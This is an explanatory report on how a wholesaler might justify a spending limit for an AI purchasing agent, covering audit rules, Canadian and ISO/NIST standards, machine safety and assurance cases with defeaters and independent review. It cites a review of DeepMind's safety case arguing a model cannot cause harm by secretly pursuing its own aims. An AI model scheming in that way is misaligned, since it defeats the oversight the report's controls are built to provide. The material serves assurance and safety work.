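A clean audit opinion is also weak evidence that the agent meets a loss limit of $500 a week, because auditors look mainly for much larger errors. A material weakness is a failure of control that leaves a reasonable possibility that the company won't prevent or catch a material misstatement in time. Auditors often start from about 5% of pre-tax profit when judging what is material, although a smaller error can matter too, for instance if it hides fraud. At a company that earns $100 million before tax, 5% is $5 million, the value of everything the wholesaler's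 agent buys in 12 weeks.

An older duty fits purchasing better. Since 1977, US securities law has required listed companies to keep accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's authorisation. The SEC applied this requirement to email fraud in 2018, when it reported that criminals had tricked nine listed companies into paying out nearly $100 million. It brought no charges against the companies but warned others to design their controls with such fraud in mind. After that warning, a listed company would have trouble defending controls that let its agent change a supplier's bank details because of an email.

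The gateway is much easier to audit than the agent because it applies each rule the same way every time. An auditor can test a rule a few times and then check that nobody has changed it. The company should rely on the gateway for its formal controls and keep a record of who can raise the spend ceiling and who approved each change.

### Public buyers in Canada

A public body must also be fair to the people and companies its decisions affect. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is one of the most detailed rules on how to do this. It is mandatory policy for federal departments and covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. An administrative decision is, roughly, one that an official makes under legal powers and that affects somebody's rights, privileges or interests.

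Ranking bids or barring a supplier probably affects someone in this way, but restocking napkins under an existing contract probably doesn't. When a decision does affect someone this way, the department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the decision, the data, the people affected and the safeguards. The score puts the system at one of four levels.

| Level | Share of maximum score | Typical effects of a decision | Can the system decide alone? |
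|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Brief and reversible | Yes |
| II | 26% to 50% | Short-term and probably reversible | Yes |
| III | 51% to 75% | Lasting and hard to reverse | No, a person makes the final decision |
| IV | Over 75% | Permanent and irreversible | No, a person makes the final decision |

The department must publish the assessment, tell people that it uses automation, explain decisions and offer a way to challenge them. The requirements for explanation and outside review are stricter at higher levels.

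The directive bases an agent's freedom on how reversible the harm is, as the wholesaler's failure table does. But the directive covers harm to the people affected, while the table mostly lists the wholesaler's own losses. For example, a supplier that an agent wrongly bars for six months may lose its business while the department saves money. Private companies can use the questionnaire too, and it would be a sensible check before an agent starts choosing new suppliers.

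### What ISO and NIST standards add

A vendor may tell the wholesaler that it is certified to ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI. Auditors check that the organisation has a policy, names the people responsible, assesses risks, reviews its own work and corrects problems. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a check every year.

Certification applies to the management system and does not measure any agent's reliability. A certified company could run an agent that gets one order in 100 wrong if it had assessed the risk, accepted it through its own process and kept the records. The certificate may also cover only part of the company. A buyer should ask which products and offices it covers and request the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the vendor adopted and the reasons for leaving out the others.

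The certificate still has some value, because a vendor that records incidents and controls changes is more likely to warn the wholesaler before it replaces a model. For companies that already have ISO certificates for quality or information security, the extra work is moderate because the standards share a structure. But the certificate does not give the legal presumption of conformity that comes with the EU's harmonised standards.

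**ISO/IEC 42005**, from 2025, is guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect people and society, and organizations can't be certified against it. The assessor describes the system's intended uses and foreseeable misuses, identifies the people affected and considers both benefits and harms. For the wholesaler, those people would include the hospital patients who need thickener and the supplier's clerk who has to sort out a mistaken order, both of whom could be missing from a list of financial losses.

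The NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is more helpful for measurement. It divides the work into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. In the wholesaler's case, governing includes naming the person who signs the loss limits, mapping produces the failure table, measuring covers the tests and live trials, and managing covers the gateway, the alarms and the decision to stop. The framework is voluntary and suits companies of any size, so it works well as a checklist for finding missing tasks. The company still has to choose the tests, sample sizes and pass marks.

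### When the agent's decision moves equipment

If the wholesaler installs driverless forklifts and lets the agent decide which pallets they fetch, a bad decision could send a forklift towards a person.

IEC 61508 is the basic international standard for electronic systems that keep equipment safe. It applies to safety functions, such as a scanner that stops the forklift when somebody steps in front of it. An engineer works out how much each function must reduce the risk and assigns it a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. A function that operates often or continuously at SIL 2 must average fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, or about 114 years. The standard also prescribes how to design, test and document the software, because engineers cannot demonstrate such a low failure rate by watching the system run.

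A language model could not plausibly meet these requirements today, so the sensible design keeps the agent out of the safety function. The agent can request a pallet from aisle 4, while the forklift's certified system limits the speed and stops for people. If the agent could switch off the scanner or raise the speed limit in a crowded aisle, it would become part of the safety function and the standard would apply to it.

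The agent's errors still matter when it is kept outside the safety system, because each time it sends a forklift into an occupied aisle, safety depends on the scanner working. IEC 61508 does not allow anyone to claim that a control system designed without the standard's safety methods will fail dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. British nuclear guidance placed a similar limit on claims for software. The engineer should therefore assume that the agent will make dangerous requests and check that the scanner can handle them.

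The same question arises without robots. An agent that can change a cold store's temperature to save electricity needs a separate control that keeps the food cold whatever the agent requests.

Companies usually encounter IEC 61508 and related standards through machinery law, a customer's contract or an insurer's conditions. In the EU, a new Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027. The Digital Omnibus moved most of the rules for AI in machinery into that regulation, and the European Union has told the Commission to add AI safety requirements that apply by 2 August 2028. A company buying a forklift in 2027 should ask the maker how it plans to meet those requirements.

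### Rules written for agents

Most official standards for agents are still plans. NIST maintains a catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, which US federal agencies must use. An overlay is a selection of these controls for one kind of system, with advice on applying them. NIST (2025) proposed overlays for AI in August of that year, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents.

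NIST had published neither of its two agent overlays by 20 October 2026. On that date, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* changed the project's name from COSAiS to COSIS, following a presidential order that replaced "AI" with "SI" in federal documents. The project page still described both agent overlays as proposed use cases, and its only overlay draft was an annotated outline for predictive AI. A vendor that advertises compliance with NIST's agent overlays is therefore citing documents that NIST has not published.

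When the overlays are published, they will probably help the wholesaler restrict logins and protect the agent's memory. They address the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so they are unlikely to help with an agent that misjudges how many gloves to buy.

NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative, launched in early 2026, has a wider scope. Pillsbury (2026), a law firm, expects it to cover security, agent identity, cooperation between different vendors' agents, and testing. It creates no binding rules, but Pillsbury points out that NIST's frameworks often influence what regulators and large customers ask for. The initiative is therefore more urgent for a wholesaler that sells to government agencies or banks than for one that sells to cafés.

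Singapore's advice is more practical. Its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, is voluntary guidance for companies that use agents. It recommends that they set limits on what an agent can do before it starts work, make named people accountable, add technical controls at each stage and teach users what the agent can and cannot do. It considers whether an agent can change data or only read it, and whether its actions can be reversed. It also recommends human approval at important points and warns that people come to trust automation too much.

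This is the closest official guidance to the wholesaler's approach, and a small company could use it as a starting point for its plan. However, it contains no method for calculating a spend ceiling, and a company doesn't receive a certificate for following it.

**AIUC-1** is a certification standard for AI agents, developed by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US startup. It covers security, safety, reliability, privacy, accountability and harm to society. Outside auditors assess the vendor's controls, and the agent must also pass technical tests. The certificate lasts a year, with new tests at least every quarter. These tests make AIUC-1 more relevant to an agent's behaviour than ISO/IEC 42001, and better suited to products that change often.

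Several parties profit from the standard. The startup also sells insurance for AI agents, so wider use of its standard brings it customers. Auditors earn fees from the vendors they assess, and vendors use the certificate to win sales. An insurer has a reason to test carefully, because it pays when an insured agent fails. But it can also protect itself by charging a higher premium or setting a low limit on payouts, neither of which improves the agent's purchasing decisions.

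The certificate also covers only the vendor's product, which the wholesaler will connect to its own suppliers, stock data and gateway. The wholesaler should ask for the test report, including the number of attempts, the failures and the model version. If the vendor also offers insurance, the policy should state whether it covers losses from ordinary mistaken orders or only from attacks.

### Nobody sets the acceptable error rate

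None of these laws and standards specifies how many wrong orders an agent may place. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which their makers must declare in the instructions, but it sets no minimum figure. NIST's framework expressly leaves risk tolerance to each organisation, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires companies to set their own criteria. Sarbanes-Oxley audits use materiality, which depends on the size of the company. Even the EU's trading rules, which require limits on orders, leave firms to choose most of the amounts.

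The failure rates in IEC 61508 apply to safety functions, and the engineer must decide how much risk is tolerable before using them. Nobody can convert a rate such as one dangerous failure in a million hours into an acceptable amount of surplus stock.

A common figure would be hard to set because one serious error in 1,000 orders may be acceptable for napkins but reckless for hospital supplies. Without a common figure, a vendor cannot answer the finance director's question by claiming to "meet the standard". The wholesaler has to defend its own limits of $500 a week and $60,000 for a single fault.

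| Case | What binds by law | What an auditor or customer may require | Voluntary guidance to start with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private wholesaler | Contract and food safety law. In the EU, also disclosure that the agent is an AI, staff training, and GDPR for decisions about people | ISO/IEC 42001 or AIUC-1 from the vendor, and loss limits from an insurer | Singapore's framework and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework |
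| Company listed in the US | The laws above that apply to its business, plus Sarbanes-Oxley and the duty to keep accounting controls | Evidence that the gateway works and that the company controls access and changes | NIST's framework, and its agent overlays once they exist |
| Canadian federal buyer | Procurement law, and as mandatory policy the Directive on Automated Decision-Making if the agent affects somebody's rights or interests | Access to the vendor's records and test results, if the department writes it into the contract | ISO/IEC 42005 |
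| EU delivery firm directing drivers | GDPR and the ban on inferring workers' emotions now, platform work rules once national law includes them, and high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 if it allocates work by behaviour | Customers' safety requirements, including IEC 61508 where the agent can affect a machine's safety functions | ISO/IEC 42005 and Singapore's framework |

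## Putting the evidence together in an assurance case

The wholesaler now has test results, months of live records, gateway logs and a signed set of loss limits. It still has to explain why these justify letting the agent spend money. An assurance case sets out that explanation so that someone else can find its weak points.

### What a case contains

An assurance case starts with a top claim, which is a statement that is either true or false, and a description of the setting in which the claim applies. The author breaks the top claim into sub-claims that are easier to check. The author then gives an argument for why the top claim must be true if the sub-claims are, and supports each sub-claim with evidence such as a test report or a log.

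The case also lists the doubts, which engineers call defeaters, that could break each link. Suppose the wholesaler claims that its gateway refuses every order above $4,000, and cites a test. If a supplier then confirms an order for $4,600 that no buyer approved, the claim is false. If the testers used an old copy of the gateway, the claim may still be true, but the test no longer supports it. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording why someone raised each doubt, what assumptions it rests on and how much damage it could do. An author who dismisses a doubt should record the reason so that a reviewer can check it.

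According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases, which are assurance cases about safety, in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil, the railways and other British industries adopted them after their own disasters, as regulators began to set goals and leave operators to show how they met them.

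### The wholesaler's case

The gateway has so far refused orders above $2,000 unless a buyer approves them. The purchasing manager of the invented wholesaler wants to raise that limit, so the top claim is:

> The current version of the agent may order listed products from the 120 approved suppliers at up to $4,000 an order. Serious errors will cost at most $500 a week on average, and no single fault will cost more than $60,000.

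The claim covers the US warehouse, where risky orders, such as those for twice the usual quantity, still go to a buyer. It leaves out the Dutch depot, the rerouting of shipments, and the hospital's thickener, which has a limit measured in stock rather than money and needs its own case.

If serious errors are rare enough, the average loss stays within $500 a week. If the gateway limits spending and someone notices a fault within a day, no single fault can cost more than $60,000. Good records let an outsider check these claims. Somebody has to keep the assurance case up to date because models, prices and suppliers change.

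| Sub-claim | Main evidence | Weakest point | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious errors are rare enough | Live orders, replays and simulations | Errors may come in bursts, and staff may miss some | One serious error among the larger orders |
| The cost of any fault is limited | The gateway refused every forbidden test order, and the worst case is $52,000 | The share of spending lost, 40%, is an average | An order that bypasses the gateway, or a share of 47% |
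| Someone notices a fault within a day | Alarm tests, drills and a log of the daily scan | One buyer does the scan | One missed scan |
| Records show who authorised each order | Staff traced 50 random orders from the records alone | The saved copies may omit something the agent read | An order that nobody can trace |
| The case is up to date | A named owner, a version check and a quarterly review | The provider might change the model without notice | A model version that differs from the one tested |

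The error rate is the hardest part of the case to support at the higher limit, because few of the orders so far were large. Suppose that 50 of the 500 weekly orders are worth between $2,000 and $4,000. Over 24 weeks the agent has proposed 1,200 of these, and buyers found no serious errors in them. That rules out an error rate above about one in 400, or one error every eight weeks. Each error could cost about $1,600 after cancellations and returns, so the large orders might lose $200 a week. Losses from the other 450 weekly orders must then stay within the remaining $300. If their errors cost $1,000 each, they can have at most one error in 1,500 orders. Showing this takes 4,500 orders with no serious errors.

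Suppose the agent has passed both counts. A single serious error among the large orders would raise the upper bound on their error rate to about one in 250. The total possible loss would then be about $620 a week, and the purchasing manager would have to keep the old limit or collect more evidence.

Correct orders can also hide bad decisions. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) points out that a good outcome does not show that the whole course of action was acceptable. An agent might order the right number of napkins, 40 cases, after relying on an old stock count even though it had already seen the correction. The order broke no rule and lost no money, but the same mistake could make the agent buy too much next time. Staff should therefore read the full records of some correct orders too, and compare what the agent knew with what it did.

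Good records are a requirement in their own right. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses a scenario about a company's procurement agent to explain that a purchase can make business sense and still fail assurance because nobody can establish who authorised it or replay what happened. Software can enforce an approval threshold at purchase, but someone has to test afterwards whether the records are complete. Tracing 50 of the wholesaler's orders is a modest test, since 50 successes rule out only a failure rate above about 6%.

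### How one missed check breaks the top claim

The third sub-claim depends on a buyer who scans the day's orders at 4 p.m. If a fault starts just after Monday's scan, the buyer finds it on Tuesday, within 24 hours, and the worst case stays at $52,000.

Suppose the buyer is ill on Tuesday and nobody takes over. The fault runs until 4 p.m. on Wednesday, so the agent and the backup program can each spend a second day's allowance, and the worst case doubles to $104,000. An alarm might catch the fault sooner, but only if somebody had foreseen that kind of fault. The top claim is false even if no fault occurs that week, because it is about what a fault could cost.

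The top claim needs all five sub-claims, so it is unsupported even though the other four still hold. Averaging the five would give a misleadingly reassuring score of 80%.

A ceiling low enough to make two-day detection acceptable would also block good orders. The wholesaler would do better to train a second buyer and have the gateway reject new orders from 4 p.m. until someone records the scan. A missed scan would then delay some orders instead of doubling the possible loss.

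### Published methods for building a case

**The BIG argument** comes from the University of York. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded: it weighs safety against values such as privacy and fairness, connects the social and technical arguments, and builds on established safety practice. Habli and colleagues divide a case into four linked arguments, about

- the ethics of using the system
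- the safety of the whole system
- any AI model trained for one purpose
- any general-purpose model

The wholesaler rents a general-purpose model, so it can skip the third argument. Most of its own case belongs under the second, which covers backups, monitoring and human oversight. It could reuse an impact assessment based on ISO/IEC 42005 for the ethics argument.

**The reusable templates** in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) give more help with writing the case. The paper reviewed 112 studies and found that many claimed a system was "no worse" than another without defining how much worse would matter. At most 10% linked their claims to monitoring after release. The templates set out types of claim, argument and evidence, which the paper combines into patterns for common problems. The wholesaler could use one pattern for meeting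 numerical limits and another for updates, which compares each new version with the last and records who approved it.

Lee and colleagues also tried a pattern on government purchasing. Two people normally score each tender, and the trial replaced one of them with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. On 200 synthetic tenders, the rate of inconsistent reviews was 3.0% for two people and 2.8% for a person and the model. Lee and colleagues conclude that the new arrangement is no worse than using two people.

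That conclusion needs care, because the paper set its tolerance at 5% and reports the tested difference as −0.2% in one place and 2.8% in another. If the tolerance applies to the increase over two human reviewers, the rate could rise from 3% to 8% and still pass. Agreement between reviewers also doesn't show that either is right. The model scored bids but bought nothing, so the trial provides no evidence about ordering.

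**The Composable Assurance Framework**, described in Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, updates an assurance case automatically. It turns each piece of evidence into a record that software can read, listing the property tested, the measure, the result, the conditions and a link to the logs. Rules combine the records, and software blocks any release that breaks the company's policy.

In Zhao's example, a chatbot has 8,000 documents that are 95% accurate and gains 2,000 more that are 80% accurate. The software calculates a new accuracy of 92% without testing again. Later, the chatbot's error rate in use rises from 2% to 5%, and the software restores the previous version.

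Both steps would be risky for an ordering agent. A weighted average works for a set of documents, but a new tool can change how an agent handles every order, so the agent needs a new test. The rollback might not even help Zhao's chatbot. Its errors likely arose because people had begun asking about topics its documents did not cover well, and an older version would probably cover them no better. Similarly, if an agent struggled with the December rush, an older version would probably struggle too.

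The framework is better suited to facts that software can observe directly. For example, it could check every hour that the model version matches the tested one, and signal the gateway to stop if nobody has recorded the 4 p.m. scan. Zhao suggests adding reviews signed by experts for matters of judgement.

For the wholesaler, the templates are the best starting point. York's arguments can serve as a check for omissions, and automatic updates can cover the few facts that software can measure. Nobody seems to have tried any of the three on an agent that buys goods, or to have published an assurance case for such an agent in live use.

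The closest design, *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), is for agents that make payments and bookings. The parties write their limits in a formal language. In the paper's example, a travel agent may spend up to €2,000, book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and send a passport only to the consulate. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action stays within the limits, and a program refuses any action without a valid proof.

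The proof relies on conditions outside the software, such as a payment firm that accepts instructions only through the protected route. An assurance case therefore labels each condition as proved, assigned to a named party, mitigated or accepted as a risk. The wholesaler could, for example, assign the cancellation terms to its suppliers by contract, mitigate misread price lists with a buyer's approval, and accept that an overcharge below 5% may last until someone compares the invoices. Ciliberto and colleagues offer their labels as an illustration and have not tested the approach in practice. They also warn that software can perfectly enforce a badly written contract, such as one that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates.

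### Why a case can mislead

The team that writes an assurance case usually wants to conclude that the agent is safe. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) warns that developers may try to demonstrate safety instead of assessing it, for example by choosing tests that are unlikely to reveal a dangerous ability. The wholesaler's team could do this without being dishonest, by replaying the quiet months because their records are tidier.

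Even in industries with far more experience, safety cases have become paper exercises that do little for safety. The official review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 highlighted this problem. Habli and colleagues favour safety cases but acknowledge critics' point that no robust evidence shows that requiring them works. Industries have adopted them mainly because the idea seems sensible.

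**False precision** is another danger. Suppose the wholesaler's team is 95% confident in each of the five sub-claims. Multiplying the figures gives 77% for the top claim, but this assumes that the sub-claims fail independently. It also gives a guess about the records the same weight as the error-rate figure, which comes from counting orders. *Defeater Cards* warns that people can manipulate such figures to create an "illusion of rigor". It is more honest to give numbers only when they come from counts, and to describe the other doubts in words.

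Evidence about a model may also be weak evidence about the system that uses it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. They judged that the tests gave moderate support to claims about the test tasks but only weak support to claims about real use. The case didn't make clear whether "the model" included its tools and memory. It also assumed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and the reviewers gave Knight Capital's runaway trading software as a counterexample. An ordering agent whose controls fail can likewise cause a large loss without being especially cunning.

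Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make the broadest criticism of these cases in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They argue that AI developers use the term "safety case" without following the practice behind it. Developers typically test a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because they found nothing dangerous. Aerospace engineers instead reduce risks throughout an engine's design, and testing is only one part of their argument that it is safe to use. Habli also co-wrote the BIG argument, so the critique favours the tradition he works in, but the comparison with aerospace is fair.

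Feakins and colleagues also reply to people who doubt that safety cases are worth writing. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had argued that writing them harms people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues had worried that developers could stop testing once they had one convincing argument. Feakins and colleagues answer that developers writing a proper case gather evidence from the start of design until the system is retired, so these objections apply only to cases done badly. They are right about how the method is meant to work, but a company under pressure to launch may not follow it. The Nimrod's safety case was done badly even though its industry already knew how to write a proper one.

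The wholesaler cannot fully follow the aerospace example, because it had no part in training the model. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, note that developers of leading models do not currently give customers a safety case for the model to build on. The wholesaler must therefore base its argument on what it controls, such as the gateway, the records and the daily scan. It should also start writing the case when it draws up the failure table, because a case started the week before launch comes too late to change the design.

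### Independent review

Someone who gains nothing from a launch should try to prove the case wrong. In the DeepMind review, six people each spent about one day a week for three months, roughly four months of work for one person, and completed only one round of comments. A wholesaler risking $60,000 needs less, and a buyer from another company and a security specialist could do a useful review in a week or two.

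*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers list the ways the system could cause harm before they read the developer's list, and work alone before they compare notes. Otherwise they tend to overlook whatever the developer overlooked. The reviewers also wrote counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the evidence does not justify release. For the wholesaler, a reviewer might argue in a counter-case that the 1,200 large orders contained hardly any fresh food, so the $1,600 estimate for an error is too low. If the team can't answer that, it could exclude fresh food from the higher limit.

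The published evidence does not support relying on a language model alone to review an assurance case, although a model can read a long one in minutes. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four models produce 960 reviews of four assurance cases. The models were often useful. One correctly flagged that a medical infusion pump's safety case gave no evidence for its claim that overdoses were prevented. But another model reviewing the same case reported that evidence was missing for a claim that had it. The models' ratings agreed with one another about as often as they would by chance. The models also raised false alarms about supporting documents the researchers had been unable to give them.

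Those models are now old, and current ones would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But any reviewer, human or AI, needs the test logs and contracts as well as the case. The wholesaler could ask two models from different companies to list every doubt they can find, and have a person investigate each one. If the models found no problems, that would not count as evidence that the case is sound.

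### What the approver should ask

The finance director has to understand the case as well as sign it. That understanding is harder to take for granted now that AI can produce a polished document nobody has thought through. Barrett and colleagues, in their paper on understanding, propose that a decision-maker should be able to explain the case, reason with it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it and revise it. They designed tests of these abilities around a fictional robotics company but have not yet tried them on anyone.

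In a simple version, the wholesaler could ask the finance director to say, without looking at the spreadsheet, what happens to the worst-case loss if the scan moves to every second day. The finance director should in turn put these questions to the team.

- What may the agent do, and what does the case leave out?
- Who set the loss limits, and had they already seen the test results?
- Which evidence comes from this agent behind this gateway, and which comes from tests of the model alone?
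- Which sub-claim is weakest, and how little would it take to break it?
- Which simplifications do the calculations rely on, such as errors that don't come in bursts, and are they close enough to the truth?
- What did the independent reviewers object to, and why did the team dismiss any of it?
- If a sub-claim fails tonight, who reduces the agent's authority, and how quickly?
- When does this approval expire, and which changes would end it sooner?
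- What result would have led the team to recommend against approval?
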